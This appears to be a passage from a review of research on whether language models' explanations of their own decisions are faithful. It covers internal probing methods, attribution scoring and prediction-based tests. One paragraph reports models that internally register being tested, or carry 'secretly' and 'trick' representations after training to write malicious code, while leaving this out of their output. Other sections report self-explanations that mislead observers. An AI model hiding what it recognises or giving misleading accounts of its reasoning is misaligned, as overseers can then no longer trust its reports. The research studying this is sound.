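This only tests whether the model represents the link. For the other task, classifying news articles and contract clauses, Bhan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the concepts. They found a direction c for each concept by subtracting the average vector for texts without it from the average for texts with it. They then removed the concept by increasing amounts λ and fitted a line to the probability p of the model's label:

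$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda c, \qquad p = \beta_0 + \beta_1\lambda$$

A steep slope means the label depends on the concept. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that affect the label. For example, an explanation of a contract clause named three concepts, two of which affected the label, so it scored 0.67. The printed definition counts a concept when β₁ is positive, which would mean that removing the concept makes the label more likely, but this is presumably a sign error.

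The table covers cases in which the model answered correctly.

| Model | Explanation names the right link | Right link found inside the model | Faithful, linked questions | Faithful, news | Faithful, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 48% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74% | 59% | 61% | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 78% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 53% | 51% | 87% | 95% |

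On the linked questions, larger Gemma models gave more faithful explanations. On the other tasks, size made no consistent difference.

Between 20% and 31% of the explanations that named the right link failed the test because Patchscopes didn't find that link inside the model. Bhan and colleagues call these cases "explainer parrots", meaning that the model gives the expected explanation but there is no sign that it reasoned that way. The model may have associated *Persona* directly with Sweden, or Patchscopes may have missed a link that the model did use.

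Results on Socrates, a harder set of linked questions, suggest that Patchscopes may miss links that are present. Socrates comes from research on whether models can answer such questions without shortcuts. If shortcuts are less available, the link should turn up more often when the answer is right. But Patchscopes found it in 36% of Gemma-2-27B's correct answers, compared with 65% on the easier set. Gemma got only 3.4% of the Socrates questions right, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

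Even when the Gemma models answered incorrectly, Patchscopes found the right link 44% to 47% of the time. Bhan and colleagues conclude that the models often completed the first step but failed at the second. Another possible explanation is that the vector for a film title contains information about its director whether or not the question requires it.

### An explanation that input-level tests would pass

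For example, when asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, a model correctly answered William Chomsky but explained that her husband was Morris Halle, whose father was William Chomsky. Her husband was actually the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Patchscopes decoded the model's internal vectors as "Noam Chomsky". NeuroFaith therefore classifies the explanation as unfaithful.

Adding "the spouse of" to a question about Carol Chomsky's father changed the model's answer. The model's explanation mentions her spouse, so it would pass an insertion test. Bhan and colleagues argue that it would also pass attribution comparisons such as CC-SHAP, because "father", "spouse", "Carol" and "Chomsky" matter for both the answer and the explanation. They offer this as an illustration and don't report the scores.

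The explanation is false, since Morris Halle was not Carol Chomsky's husband. It is less certain that the model reached its answer through Noam Chomsky. The decoded vectors come from the end of the name "Carol Chomsky", and a model might associate that surname with Noam Chomsky in any sentence. Decoding the same token in a question about her birthplace would show whether the association depends on being asked about her spouse.

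Bhan and colleagues checked NeuroFaith against the models' behaviour. For instance, if a model answers wrongly and its explanation names the wrong director, telling it the right director should help more than if the explanation had already named the right one. If NeuroFaith identifies faithful explanations, this pattern should be stronger among them. They ran this test and two others on the three Gemma models, giving nine combinations of test and model. On 352 questions, NeuroFaith did better in six of the nine than an insertion test and, where it was practical to run, an attribution comparison. Some of the leads were small, and in two combinations NeuroFaith's result was the opposite of what was expected. Across the full dataset, eight of the nine results were in the expected direction.

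Adding a "faithfulness" direction to the model's internal vectors turned 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations into ones that passed NeuroFaith's test. The direction also came from NeuroFaith, so part of the gain could come from satisfying the test rather than reporting the reasoning better.

### Patching effects for answers and explanations

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses activation patching in a comparison similar to CC-SHAP. According to Bhan and colleagues, the method scores parts of the model by their effect on the answer and by their effect on the explanation, then measures the correlation between the two sets of scores.

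A high correlation means that the same parts of the model helped produce both the answer and the explanation, which input scores can't show. But the comparison doesn't measure what those parts represent. In the addition case, Haiku may well have written "6 + 9 = 15" using the same addition-table feature that gave it the final 5 of 95. The answer and the explanation would then share an important component, and the explanation could score fairly high despite describing the wrong method.

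### Which internal states a model can report

Haiku may have misdescribed its method because it could not put the real one into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues presented evidence that models can report only a small part of what they compute. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to people, who can describe a plan but not the brain circuits that control their posture.

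To find the reportable part, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the vector h at one position affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an internal vector by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text. J is averaged over many prompts because a vector could lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. If a concept tends to produce its own name across many contexts, the model is ready to put that concept into words.

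When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. In its middle layers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The lens selects representations because they lead to words, so models can, unsurprisingly, report them. More importantly, these representations also support reasoning. When they were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features were outside this set.

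This suggests a reason for the uneven results in Haiku. A diagnosis is a named concept, which a model might both reason with and report. A feature for sums near 92 may belong to the automatic processing that the model can't describe, in which case the model could only give a plausible guess when asked about it. This is a hypothesis, since the two studies used different models and methods. The lens results also fit Atkinson and colleagues' suggestion that preferences stored in late layers arrive too late for a model to report. The lens finds abstract concepts mainly in the middle layers, while the last few layers are tied to the next word.

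A model that can report a concept won't necessarily do so. In safety tests, the lens found words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, even when its output didn't mention this. In a model trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". A self-explanation can therefore leave out something the model could have reported. Better training might correct such omissions, but it would be harder to correct explanations of processes that the model can't report at all.

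Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the newly trained representations removed most of the improvement. This is evidence that the representations a model uses to report can also guide what it does, although it doesn't show that any particular report is accurate.

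### How accurate the internal evidence is

Internal methods have their own errors, and some are larger than those of a simple deletion test. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successful cases. Those examples can refute a particular self-explanation, but they can't be used to estimate how often self-explanations are faithful.

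The graphs also describe a replacement model rather than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded the easiest ones. Error terms make the two models' outputs match exactly on the prompt being studied, but the replacement could still reach that output in a different way.

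Interventions on the original model are the main safeguard, though some of their results are guaranteed in advance. Lindsey and colleagues held the values in earlier layers at levels they had chosen, so direct effects within those layers had to match the graph. They regard changes in the model's final output as the most important check.

Another gap is that the graphs show what information attention moves from one word to another, but not why, so a step that works by directing attention can be missing from them entirely. The absence of a carrying step from the addition graph is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of the two parallel paths, which researchers can test by changing them.

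Methods for locating important components also differ widely in quality. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that keeps the top-ranked components unchanged, replaces the rest with values from another input and measures how much of the original answer remains. Their method, which learns the ranking by training on this kind of replacement, scored 5.6, and the next best entry scored 1.95. A random ranking scores about 0.25, but the scale has no fixed maximum, so the scores don't show how close either method is to the truth. Their method also has an advantage, as occlusion does on deletion tests, because it learns from much the same experiment used to score it.

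All of these methods require access to the model's internal values, which the developers of most frontier models don't give to outsiders. The evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, although the report by Gurnee and colleagues received some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to questions they asked while the work was under way.

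Outside researchers can apply the same techniques to open models. *circuit-tracer*, a public software package, computes attribution graphs and changes features, but only for models that already have a trained replacement model. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. An auditor of a closed model can test whether the model's explanations fit its behaviour, but can't check its internal steps.

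## Which kind of explanation better predicts the model's next decisions

A prediction test can compare two explanations of the same decision without assuming that either is correct. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees a model's decision on one input and predicts its decision on a changed input, once with an explanation and once without. The explanation that improves the predictions more is more useful, at least for predicting the model's decisions. Researchers call this kind of usefulness simulatability.

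Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that an observer can predict a model's answer without a good explanation. The input alone may be enough to guess the answer, or the explanation may simply restate it. Even human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one commonsense dataset and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation controls for what the observer could guess from the input alone. Testing the observer on a changed input avoids much of the problem of restated answers, because knowing the original answer is no longer enough to predict the new one.

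*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, found that neither models' own reasons nor attention scores nor integrated gradients improved on predictions made without explanations, on average across 12 topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. It tested two small models, including Vicuna-7B, on yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question. GPT-4's predictions did improve when the researchers supplied explanations they knew to be true, so it was able to use a good explanation.

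### How MExGen scores a passage

The most direct recent comparison is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which Hong and Roth published in June 2026. Their attribution scores come from MExGen, the framework Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed for models that generate text. MExGen has three main steps:

1. Split the input into sentences, and smaller units such as phrases or words.
2. Remove or replace some of the units and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes or, if the model provides only text, how much the new answer differs from it.
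3. Score whole sentences first, then split only the most important ones into smaller units and score those.

Hong and Roth used token probabilities and a version of Shapley values that considers only neighbouring units. If S(x^(A)) is the measure after removing the set of units A, the score of unit s is

$$\xi_s = \sum_A \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

where A ranges over sets of units near s, and Z is the number of sets of the same size as A.

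Suppose two neighbouring sentences both name the inventor of an engine, and the model is asked who invented it. Removing one of them lowers the measure by 0.2 if the other is still there, but by 2.0 if the other is already gone. Occlusion gives the sentence a score of 0.2. MExGen also measures the effect of removing the sentence when its neighbours are missing. With one neighbour on each side, and assuming the one that doesn't name the inventor is irrelevant, its score is 0.2 + (0.2 + 2.0)/2 + 2.0 = 3.3, which reflects the sentence's importance despite the repetition. This takes at most eight runs of the model per sentence, or 160 for a passage of 20 sentences, whereas exact Shapley values would take over a million.

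### Attributions in words and the models' own reasons

Hong and Roth tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that can't be answered from the passage. They made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same passage. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other.

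The researchers put MExGen's results into fixed sentences, in three versions. When Llama correctly named Arthur Woolf as the man who patented an engine in 1805, the first version quoted the sentence about Woolf's patent as the one the model mainly relied on, the second gave only the top word, "Arthur", and the third gave both. For a fourth version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The models' own explanations were either a short justification after the answer or step-by-step reasoning before it.

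The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| MExGen's top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| MExGen's top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
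| MExGen's evidence, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| MExGen's top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The models' reasoning before the answer helped most in predicting their next decisions. But when the models justified an answer they had already given, as they do when a user asks why, MExGen's top sentence helped three to five times as much as the justification. The justifications still helped more than single words or rewritten evidence.

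These rankings depend on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers instead, the gain from MExGen's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, and the justifications added 1.6. Reasoning before the answer still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points.

Hong and Roth also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the larger ones, with and without explanations in its training data. MExGen's sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Reasoning before the answer added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, while justifications after the answer added 0.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. MExGen's advantage over the justifications therefore disappeared when the explanations were used for training.

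### Learning about the passage or about the model

The gains may come partly from what the explanations reveal about the passage. The printed prompts give GPT-5-mini both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage, so a quoted sentence supplies some of the missing text. The sentence about Woolf's patent also gives 1804 as the year he invented his method, which would answer a follow-up question about the date.

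Randomly chosen sentences added 4.5 points for Llama, compared with 16.9 for MExGen's choice, so the selection mattered. However, SQuAD's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones, so two questions can easily concern the same sentence. A stricter control would quote the sentence that a person, without running the model, considers most relevant to the first question. Showing the observer the whole passage would also help.

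The model's reasoning has the same problem. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After it was shown the model's reasoning, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly changed its prediction to no answer. That fact about the passage would help it predict any competent model.

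To measure this effect, Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. The observer's predictions improved 79% to 98% as much as they did with the target model's own reasoning, so most of the benefit was not specific to the target model. Mills and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They noted that an explanation that merely teaches calculus would help an observer predict a model that usually gets calculus right, even if the explanation's author knew nothing about the model's internal workings. They therefore used only questions without an objective answer.

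### Self-explanations from 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) gives stronger evidence that self-explanations help predict a model's decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In six of the seven tasks, the models made predictions from records, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

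For the six tasks with records, they paired each record with a real one that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids implausible combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seven tasks had 7,000 pairs in total. Five language models served as observers and saw both records in full, so an explanation couldn't help by supplying missing text.

Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

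$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an observer predicts 70 of 100 decisions correctly without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations have corrected a net 10 of 30 errors, a gain of 33%. The gains ranged from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. They varied with model size within the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

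A model can have a higher gain without being easier to predict from its explanations. With explanations, observers predicted both Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B correctly about 81.4% of the time. Claude's gain was 28%, compared with 36% for Qwen, because observers already predicted Claude more accurately without explanations.

The gain also varied widely by task. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on Moral Machines, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on Moral Machines was −30%.

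Some of the improvement comes from correcting a bias in the observers. Without explanations, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they made this mistake in 12% to 20% of those cases. An explanation might reduce the error just by making the original answer look well supported, whether or not it gave the true reason. The two strongest observers, which had less of this bias, gained only about five percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

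### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call a self-explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of the self-explanations met this definition, with rates of 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

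In one example, a car could continue ahead and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, citing the principle that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When the men and women were swapped, both models chose to swerve, though a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that they would continue.

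Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the errors. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%, but its explanations produced a gain of 36%.

### Explanations from other language models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. None of the replacements came from LIME, SHAP or any other attribution method. The table shows the average gain for up to three models per family.

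| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every model family, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations. With a baseline accuracy of around 70%, using a model's own explanation instead of another model's adds at most about one correct prediction per 100.

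One case illustrates that advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the changed record, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

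Mayne and colleagues take the overall advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But they randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so the advantage could also arise because explanations given first helped produce the answers. Reporting the advantage separately for cases where the answer came first would help distinguish these two possibilities.

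The study doesn't show whether self-explanations help observers predict the model's decisions better than attribution scores do. To test this, researchers could compute SHAP values for the same records and give them to the same observers, but they would have to control which altered records the attribution method used. If the method had already run the model on the record whose decision the observer had to predict, it would have an advantage much like the one occlusion has on deletion tests.

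### Prediction and faithfulness

An explanation can improve predictions without giving the cause of the decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. It refuses an applicant who has debts of 20% of income and has just started a job. One explanation accurately describes the debt rule, which helps predict the model's decisions on other applicants but had no effect on this refusal. Another correctly gives the new job as the reason.

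Suppose the changed application has debts of 45% and five years in the job. An observer who knows the rule about debts will correctly predict a refusal, while one who knows only the true cause of the first refusal will probably predict approval. If the debts had stayed at 20%, knowing the true cause would have led to the right prediction. The result of a prediction test therefore depends on which changes the researchers choose, and a general description of the model can lead to better predictions than a faithful explanation of one decision.

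Mills and colleagues argue that a completely faithful explanation of all of a model's behaviour must allow accurate predictions. But an explanation of a single decision can be faithful without covering the model's other decisions, so a small gain in prediction accuracy doesn't prove it unfaithful.

Accurate attribution scores can also fail to improve predictions because the observer can't use them. "Arthur" may well have been the word that most affected Llama's answer about the engine, but knowing this does little to help an observer predict Llama's answer to another question. An accurate high score for a line break would help even less. In Hong and Roth's results, adding the top word to MExGen's top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, although the observer had lost no information. The test therefore measures both what an explanation contains and how an observer responds to its wording.

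*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with evidence from inside the model. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only one of 30.

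Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an observer, had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that describe a model's internal values than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

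Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and their predictions also improved on new kinds of prompt. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. A model that learns to predict its own behaviour therefore may not explain it equally well.
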